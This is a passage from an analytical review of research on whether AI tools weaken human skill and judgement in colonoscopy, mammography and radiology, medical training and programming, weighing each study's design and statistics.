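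Possible differences in why patients were examined are a bigger worry. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for the examination is missing from the records in 37% of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains after the adjustment. Zhou also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. If the endoscopists worked faster that winter, they would have found less.

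Most of the drop came from the two centres that started with the highest rates. One fell from 39.7% to 27.6% and the other from 29.4% to 21.0%, while the remaining two fell from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible cause, because an unusually high rate is partly luck and a more ordinary one tends to follow. This could explain why some centres fell more than others, but not why all four fell, unless the first three months were lucky overall.

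It is still reasonable to think that AI caused some of the decline. Detection fell at all four centres and for most of the endoscopists, and adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the estimate. The paper also cites an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when software was marking polyps. If endoscopists at the four centres had developed a habit of looking less and waiting for the software to mark polyps, this could have lowered detection on days with and without AI.

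"Deskilling" may be the wrong word for the decline in adenoma detection if the endoscopists were making less effort. Budzyń and colleagues argue against an ordinary time trend by saying that the skills of such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a short period, but the same argument counts against deskilling. Someone with 28 years of practice is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, especially while still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. The paper's own explanation is that the endoscopists became less motivated, less focused and less responsible. The cause makes no difference to a patient with a missed adenoma, but it matters to a clinic because retraining won't do much for an expert who has stopped looking carefully.

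The choice of baseline also affects how effective the software appears. Detection with AI was 3 points higher than in unaided work during the same months, but 3 points lower than in unaided work before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the unaided group had often been using AI too and may have been performing below their earlier standard. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI before. The suggestion also depends on the before-and-after comparison, so it is no more reliable than that comparison.

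### What the critics and the authors said next

In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and shift their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist who trusts the software to notice polyps might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI off.

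This is a sensible distinction, but the Polish study does not support the letter's claim that reallocation "is already happening". If the endoscopists had moved their attention to something more useful, we would expect some other result to improve. The study did not measure how well they exposed the bowel wall, and the number of advanced adenomas did not rise.

In another letter in the same exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov raise the problem of sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. The Polish study left them out of its detection rate to match older research. The omission matters for oversight because patients still depend heavily on the endoscopist to spot these lesions. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, finds that the software's benefit for them is smaller or inconsistent.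 The Polish researchers agree that the decline could be larger for serrated lesions, but nobody has tested this.

The published reply by Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori is more cautiously worded than the earlier press quotes. They describe an association, call the work "hypothesis-generating", and say clinical studies now need to determine whether the effect is real.

### Two studies that found no decline

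In the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez found direct evidence about later unaided performance in only one study, the Polish one. But Sánchez selected studies by judgement rather than exhaustively, and left out at least two other such studies, both of which found no decline.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years after half of its examination rooms received AI. They matched 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving in the rooms without it. The other endoscopists showed no significant change in those rooms.

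A three-year follow-up is much better than a three-month one, but it also gives people plenty of time to improve for other reasons, and the study had no group of endoscopists who never used AI. The stronger endoscopists might have improved just as much without it, or more. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

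Henry and East point out that, in the same data, the endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. They suggest that the software may distract people with trivial polyps. Okumura's group respond in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether anyone saw them. They say the patients in the two kinds of room probably differed in some way the matching had missed. This explanation seems likelier, but it also shows how far such matching can fail, and the reassuring result relies on the same matching.

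The second study comes closer to the design the question needs. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure includes serrated lesions and needs no laboratory confirmation, but it relies on the endoscopist's own estimate of polyp size.

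| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced endoscopists (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with AI. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first phase and the third. The less experienced group's raw rate was about 4 points higher in the third phase than in the first, but the odds ratio was 1.03, so most of the rise seems to reflect differences between the endoscopists and patients in each phase.

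These results don't establish that skill was preserved. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and third phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the Polish odds ratio and this one, so the two studies may not disagree. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase came, on average, 24 months after the group's first colonoscopy in the study. Doctors who are still learning would normally improve over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

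The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on AI too little to lose skill. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some may have been averse to using it effectively.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast with Poland to timing. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The harm might fade after people give up AI. If so, the Polish design is the better guide to what happens during a brief software failure, and the Norwegian design is the better guide to what happens after a clinic cancels its licence. An average over a hundred procedures could also hide poor performance in the first week. The researchers could check this by separately analysing the first 20 or so colonoscopies that each endoscopist did after the AI was removed.

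The colonoscopy evidence supports a modest concern that endoscopists who regularly use AI may perform worse on days without it. It doesn't yet support the claim that experienced doctors lose the underlying skill. None of these studies randomly assigned some endoscopists to use AI and others to work without it for the whole period.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

The evidence for mis-skilling comes from a proper randomised experiment, though a very artificial one. It is the study of medical trainees and a biased AI that came up earlier. In Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, 86 medical students examined images of tissue for signs of an invented disease. Each image contained 2,500 cells in two colours, say dark and light, and the students learned a simple rule: if most of the cells are dark, the sample is positive. (For half the versions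 of the task the colours were the other way round.)

After a short training session, the students judged 60 samples. Half of them saw a label above each image with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right for 50 samples, but it wrongly called all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones positive. The other students worked alone. Neither group learned which of their answers were right. Both groups then judged 25 new samples without AI.

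While they had the AI's advice, students in the AI group got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 1% in the control group. When they later worked without it, their error rate was 26%, about three-quarters of what it had been. They also carried the error over to a kind of sample the AI had never commented on, in which exactly half of the cells were dark and no answer was correct. On these, the AI group chose the answer in line with the AI's mistake 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the control group. The AI group did slightly better on the remaining samples.

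The paper compares proportions with a test that appears to treat every answer as independent, but each student judged five 40/60 samples in the final phase, and a student who has adopted the wrong rule will tend to get all five wrong. An error rate of 26% is about 56 mistakes in 215 answers. In the most extreme case, 11 students made nearly all of them and the other 32 were unaffected. Even then, 11 affected students out of 43, against one or two in the control group, would be unlikely to arise by chance. So the main result holds, but we don't know whether the bias was spread across many students or concentrated in a few.

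The evidence for the small improvement on the other samples is much weaker. The AI group made roughly 3 mistakes and the control group 13, in 645 answers each. Two or three careless students in the control group could account for the difference, and since that group was already right 98% of the time, the AI could teach almost nothing useful.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that a single change could have produced both effects. The AI behaved as if the cutoff for a positive sample were below 40% dark cells instead of at 50%. A student who adopted that cutoff would misjudge the 40/60 samples and call the evenly split ones positive, but would make fewer mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells, which are further from the new cutoff. On this reading, the students could see the colours as well as before but had moved their cutoff. The measure d′ is designed to separate such a shift from a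 loss of ability.

A threshold should be easier to correct than a lost skill. In three further experiments in a medical setting, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warning people about the AI's errors reduced how much of its bias they acquired. Biases in real software are harder to warn about, because a hospital usually doesn't know which cases its software gets wrong.

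It would be a mistake to apply the 26% to practising doctors, because the students had an average age of 20, the disease did not exist, and the final test followed immediately. Vicente and colleagues argue that the danger could be greater in real medicine, because many of their students followed the AI even though they could have seen the right answer from the colours alone. This is plausible, but doctors eventually learn from biopsies and later visits that some of their diagnoses were wrong, and the students got no such correction.

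Students who made more of the AI's mistakes after it was gone tended to rate it as more helpful (a correlation of 0.63) and more accurate (0.61), so their own impressions would not have revealed the harm. This is a reason to be careful with clinicians' reports about their own skills. Doctors who say AI has made them worse may be right, but doctors who have learned an AI's errors have no obvious way to notice and may be among its most satisfied users.

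### Language models that suggest a diagnosis

Polyp software draws a box that an endoscopist can check by looking at it. Sánchez suggests that checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. If so, unaided diagnostic skill matters more for overseeing a language model than for overseeing a system that marks polyps. The trials so far have mostly not measured that skill.

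In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, now an old model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to make good use of a model that outperformed them, but the trial didn't measure why. They may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. The trial also can't show whether using GPT-4 changed anyone's skill, because nobody who used it took a later test without it.

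In another randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult a language model. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases. Those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully protect them.

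This is evidence of automation bias, which affects whether physicians catch a model's errors while using it, but not of deskilling. The physicians who followed the bad advice might have solved the same cases easily on their own, and the trial did not check whether they repeated the errors with later patients. The problem also isn't specific to AI. In an experiment that Sánchez also cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

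Both trials could have tested later unaided skill at little extra cost by bringing the physicians back after a week or two to work on new cases without the model. In the trial with planted errors, some of the new cases should resemble those on which the advice had been wrong. That trial would then be a version of the tissue experiment with practising doctors and realistic diagnoses.

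## Does AI weaken radiologists' own judgement?

Radiologists had computer aids long before endoscopists did. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for using the software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

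*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that US radiologists read with detection software and 129,807 read without it. The software did not improve accuracy. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and they correctly cleared between 91% and 92% of women without cancer either way.

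The study also looked separately at 107 radiologists who worked both at sites with the software and at sites without it. They caught more cancers without the software (89.6%) than with it (83.3%). Automation bias is a likely reason. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if the software had left it unmarked.

They advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The 107 radiologists read about 46,000 mammograms without the software. At the study's overall cancer rate, those would include roughly 230 cancers, so the 6-point gap amounts to about 15 cancers. The sites may also have differed in their patients or equipment.

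The same figures are mildly reassuring about lasting skill. Half of these radiologists used the software for at least 93% of their readings, yet as a group they did at least as well without it as the study's unaided readers overall. If heavy use had badly damaged their ability to detect cancer, we would expect them to have done worse. But the study didn't follow anyone's unaided reading over time, so it can't rule out a smaller loss.

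An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read the same 180 mammograms twice, once with the software and once without. The original study found no significant effect. For the reanalysis, they graded each cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it unaided, and each reader's skill by their unaided hit rate minus their false-alarm rate. With the software, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six strongest readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

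The software seems to have removed the strongest readers' advantage on the harder cancers. Without it, they had caught 40% of these cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the harder ones, so it was least helpful on the cancers that people also tended to miss.

This result justifies further tests but is weak evidence by itself. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the estimated effects, and the large drop comes from about 90 readings by six people. Part of the drop may also be regression to the mean, because these six had the highest unaided scores. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that regression to the mean had little influence, since readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught. That argument isn't very convincing with only 50 readers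 and a p-value of 0.08.

### When the AI is wrong

Modern systems are much better at finding cancer than the older software. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, retrospective studies have found them about as good as breast radiologists. Hospitals can therefore use AI to replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in some screening programmes, to sort mammograms by their likelihood of showing cancer, or, as with the older software, to advise a radiologist during the reading. A radiologist who gets good advice most of the time has more reason to trust it, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

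Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine what care a woman needs next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

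| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong. That group had only five radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists also read every mammogram with an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without one.

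A more accurate AI can also hide differences in how well people catch its errors. By these numbers, if the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, the very experienced group's overall accuracy is almost 10 percentage points higher than the inexperienced group's. If it is wrong in 5% of cases and people respond to its errors in the same way, the gap is about 4 points. The very experienced radiologists are still more than twice as likely to get the right answer when the AI is wrong, but a test of joint accuracy would barely show this difference.

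A newer experiment includes the missing unaided readings. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone, then the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

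Surprisingly, the readers did better with the AI on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% when working alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious alone, but only two did with the AI. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. If so, the AI could have raised the readers' general threshold for recalling women rather than reduced their ability to see cancer. A higher threshold would both increase missed cancers and reduce false alarms.

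Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that "reduced search effort" left lesions undetected. This may partly explain the missed cancers, but a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain why readers lost almost half their detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided against recalling the woman because the AI hadn't marked it.

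In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI detected cancer more accurately while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Focusing this way presumably helps when the AI points to the right place and hurts when it doesn't.

False alarms can also mislead readers, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When the AI flagged something that was not an aneurysm, the share of ratings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

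A colleague's opinion can also mislead people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set. A hospital worried about deference to AI should therefore check how often its radiologists defer to each other.

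### Why accurate advice may not help

Radiologists can also fail to benefit from an AI that is more accurate than most of them. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists estimated the probability that each condition was present. The researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

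The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

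To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions. In simplified form:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

The log-odds of a probability p is log[p/(1 − p)]. An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and count only the evidence the AI adds to what they already know. The best-fitting model has b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion.

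Underweighting good advice makes it less useful but should not make anyone worse off. The harm comes from the radiologists' second mistake, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own even though both are based on the same X-ray and so share much of their evidence.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition (the numbers are invented). A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance that this patient has the condition. The AI's estimate is 30%, based entirely on the same shadow. This adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 20%. But 30% is well above the base rate, and a radiologist who follows the model treats it as fresh evidence and moves to about 30%. If they recommend further tests whenever the chance is above 25%, the AI has changed their decision for no good reason.

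Radiologists gave the AI too little weight here but readily followed its mistakes in the mammography experiments, where the task was different. Dratsch's radiologists got a single suggested category, while Agarwal's got probabilities after seeing 50 examples of the AI's output. The weights are also averages. Some radiologists relied on the AI much more than others, and 48% did better with it.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data on the same 227 radiologists and found that, among those with similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy improved more with AI. This correlation doesn't prove that training people to judge their own accuracy would help. But tests of the skills needed to oversee AI should record confidence as well as answers, because radiologists have to decide whether to trust their own reading or the AI's when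 the two disagree.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better. This would remove automation bias from the cases radiologists read. Radiologists would also rarely practise on the cases the AI handles, and would get little experience of checking its work.

### The best evidence for reading with AI

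All of this is compatible with AI improving screening. The strongest evidence that it does comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. As Sánchez reports, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers may not benefit women if the extra ones are harmless and dangerous ones are still missed. The trial's latest results therefore cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's test for AI being no worse but did not show that it was better. AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers and standard reading caught 73.8%, while both correctly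 cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

For a screening programme deciding whether to adopt AI now, the Swedish trial is much better evidence than an experiment with ten readers and an unusual number of AI errors. If radiologists in the trial sometimes overlooked a cancer because the AI hadn't marked it, the results already reflect those misses.

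However, the trial's main outcomes do not include how well radiologists later read without AI. It also randomised women rather than radiologists, so testing the radiologists afterwards would not show how their skill would have developed without AI. The 44% reduction in workload could affect skill too. If a programme keeps the same staff on screening, each will get much less practice. If it uses fewer readers, each may get as much practice as before, but fewer people will have the skill and there will perhaps be fewer places for trainees to learn it.

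### Radiologists in training

Trainees have the most to lose if AI does the work that would have taught them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study in which residents reassessed mammograms with AI, notes that residents are still learning to recognise patterns and decide what counts as suspicious. They need repeated exposure to do this reliably.

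Another 2026 study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave residents cancer risk estimates from a language model, some of them deliberately wrong. Residents chose the right next step in 84% of assessments when the estimate was correct and 67% when it was wrong. Early-stage residents became significantly less accurate when the estimate was wrong, but advanced residents did not.

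Both studies are about what residents do while using AI. The experiment with biased advice about tissue samples did include a later test without AI, but it used an invented disease and a simple rule. A comparable study in radiology would randomly assign residents to learn from mammograms with or without AI, then have both groups read new mammograms without AI weeks later. The test should include cancers that the AI misses.

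Experienced readers did better than beginners in most of these experiments, but the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study had learned to read mammograms before modern AI was common. Residents who train with AI may therefore not become less vulnerable to its errors as they gain experience.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, proposes nine skills for residents, such as forming their own reading before opening the AI's and keeping a record of disagreements. He points out that none of them "is about finding the cancer", and thinks that training people to beat machines at detection is the wrong goal. Most of the list is good advice, but it would be a mistake to treat detection as a secondary skill. When an AI misses a cancer and shows nothing suspicious, a radiologist can catch the error only by finding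 the cancer, and knowing that the AI sometimes fails doesn't tell them where to look.

### What changes over years of use

Most of these experiments last only a few sessions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed almost 400 radiologists in a US hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

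The drop from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. Patient deaths did not noticeably change, which is somewhat reassuring, but deaths depend on much more than how a scan is read. Each radiologist also read nearly twice as many scans per month, up from 5.3 to 10.4, so their own skill may have improved through practice.

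A hospital can't use the agreement rate to measure oversight either. Radiologists who hovered the cursor over only 8% of the AI's alerts agreed with its positive findings 81% of the time, and so did those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group tended to bypass the AI while the second examined its findings closely. The two groups might perform very differently on a scan where the AI was wrong. A hospital could help test this by planting a few false alerts in old scans.

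The researchers plan to use the staggered introduction of the AI to estimate its effect on diagnostic skill. They will still have to separate unaided skill from performance with the AI switched on.

So far, there is good evidence that wrong AI advice can make radiologists miss cancers they are able to find, but much less evidence about whether years of AI use reduce that ability. In the UK experiment, readers working alone caught a median of 71% of the cancers the AI missed, but this fell to 39% when they used the AI six weeks later. Given the short gap and the readers' limited previous experience with AI support, as reported by Hall, the drop shows reliance on the AI rather than lost skill. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to test whether readers who use AI for several years get worse at finding such cancers on their own, compared with similar readers who don't use it.

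## Do programmers who use AI learn to find its errors?

Unlike most of the radiology experiments, the programming study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) was a randomised trial that tested people afterwards without AI. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the language Python. The AI company Anthropic supported the work through a fellowship programme.

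Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts one job and works on others while it waits. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution to both tasks on request.

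Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood Trio's main concepts, could tell what a piece of code does, and could find and explain errors (debugging). Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code because a web search or an AI can easily fix syntax errors.

People who had used the assistant averaged 50% and those who had not averaged 67%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by those averages. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is unrelated to d′), with a p-value of 0.01. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who worked without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

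The assistant did not save significant time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. However, all the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The time result is probably a poor guide to current tools. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, found that AI made developers' tasks take 19% longer in early 2025. Developers who returned for a later study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more.

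The gap in quiz scores was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is tentative, but a plausible reason is that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, with a median of three compared with one for AI users. Programmers can learn a central idea from some of those errors. In Trio, for example, a programmer has to write "await" before calling certain functions. If they forget, the program prepares the job but never runs it, and Python prints a warning. Someone who has puzzled over that warning has a better chance of spotting the same mistake in an AI's code.

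The debugging questions are the part of the quiz closest to the skill oversight requires, because supervising an AI programmer means finding and fixing its errors. They were probably easier than real oversight in one respect, because people answering them knew to look for an error, while an AI's code usually looks finished.

More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. But nobody had used Trio before, so the trial is evidence of never-skilling and can't show whether experts lose skills they already have. The result fits Greengrass's point that an experienced person is a novice when the problem is unfamiliar.

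The setting may have exaggerated the loss. Participants received a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as possible and had no reason to think they would need Trio again. An engineer who has to maintain the code next month has more reason to learn how it works.

### Asking for code and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

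| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
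| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the trial can't show that AI does no harm to those who ask it for explanations, although that may be true.

Stronger programmers may have been more inclined to ask about concepts. In the extreme case, the 12 high scorers were the strongest half of the AI group and should be compared with the strongest half of the other group, who would have averaged about 84% if scores followed a bell curve. On those assumptions, even the people who used AI "well" learned a good deal less than they would have without it.

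The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest. Handing over the debugging may have stopped them from learning, or they may have kept asking because they were already struggling. The group had only four people, so one or two having a bad day could account for much of the result.

People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it. This comparison wasn't randomised either, but it suggests that effort is not enough without thinking about the code. Help that demands more thought may not always teach more. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), students whose AI teaching assistant gave direct help were somewhat more likely to find a bug and explain the fix than students whose assistant replied with Socratic questions.

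### Does the gap last?

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had 55 computer science students write three short programs using either ChatGPT or a web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better programs (89% against 69%) but remembered less about them. They scored 41% on a recall test straight afterwards, compared with 53% for the web search group. The gap remained two days later, when the scores were 39% and 52%.

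The gap lasted at least 48 hours, but it is partly a gap in memory. Some questions were about details of the student's own program, and people unsurprisingly remember less about code they didn't write. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study of novices learning Python, in which AI had no significant effect on retention immediately or a week later.

Studies of whole courses are more reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. When the exam barred AI, students who had learned with it did about as well as those who hadn't, with an average difference of −0.06 standard deviations (95% interval −0.36 to 0.24). When students could keep using AI in the exam, they did 0.76 standard deviations better, so students' performance with a tool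 can be a misleading measure of what they have learned.

The result for exams without AI does not prove that AI is harmless. A 90% interval would run from about −0.31 to 0.19, so the studies narrowly fail an equivalence test with limits of 0.3 standard deviations. Six of the ten studies were not proper experiments, and effects varied widely. The result does not really contradict the Trio trial, since an average near zero is compatible with large losses in some settings. Students on a ten-week course also have time to catch up on what the AI did for them in week two, especially if they know they can't use it in the exam, whereas people who take a quiz within the hour do not.

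The largest long-term study, Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for a pattern of practice that AI might produce, in which users solve more problems at the first attempt and make fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

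This association appeared only among users who had not reached either of two elite contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Among recent entrants who had reached one of them, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a bigger shift towards the AI-like pattern was associated with higher team scores (p = 0.055). Yao argues that some people use AI to support their practice while others use it to avoid practising, and that the qualifying rounds filter out the second group.

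That may be true, but programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, which could explain the contest result without any help from AI. Codeforces ratings are also an imperfect measure of unaided skill, because the site does not enforce any restriction on AI. Ratings are relative, so an honest user's rating can fall when other people have an AI solve the contest problems.

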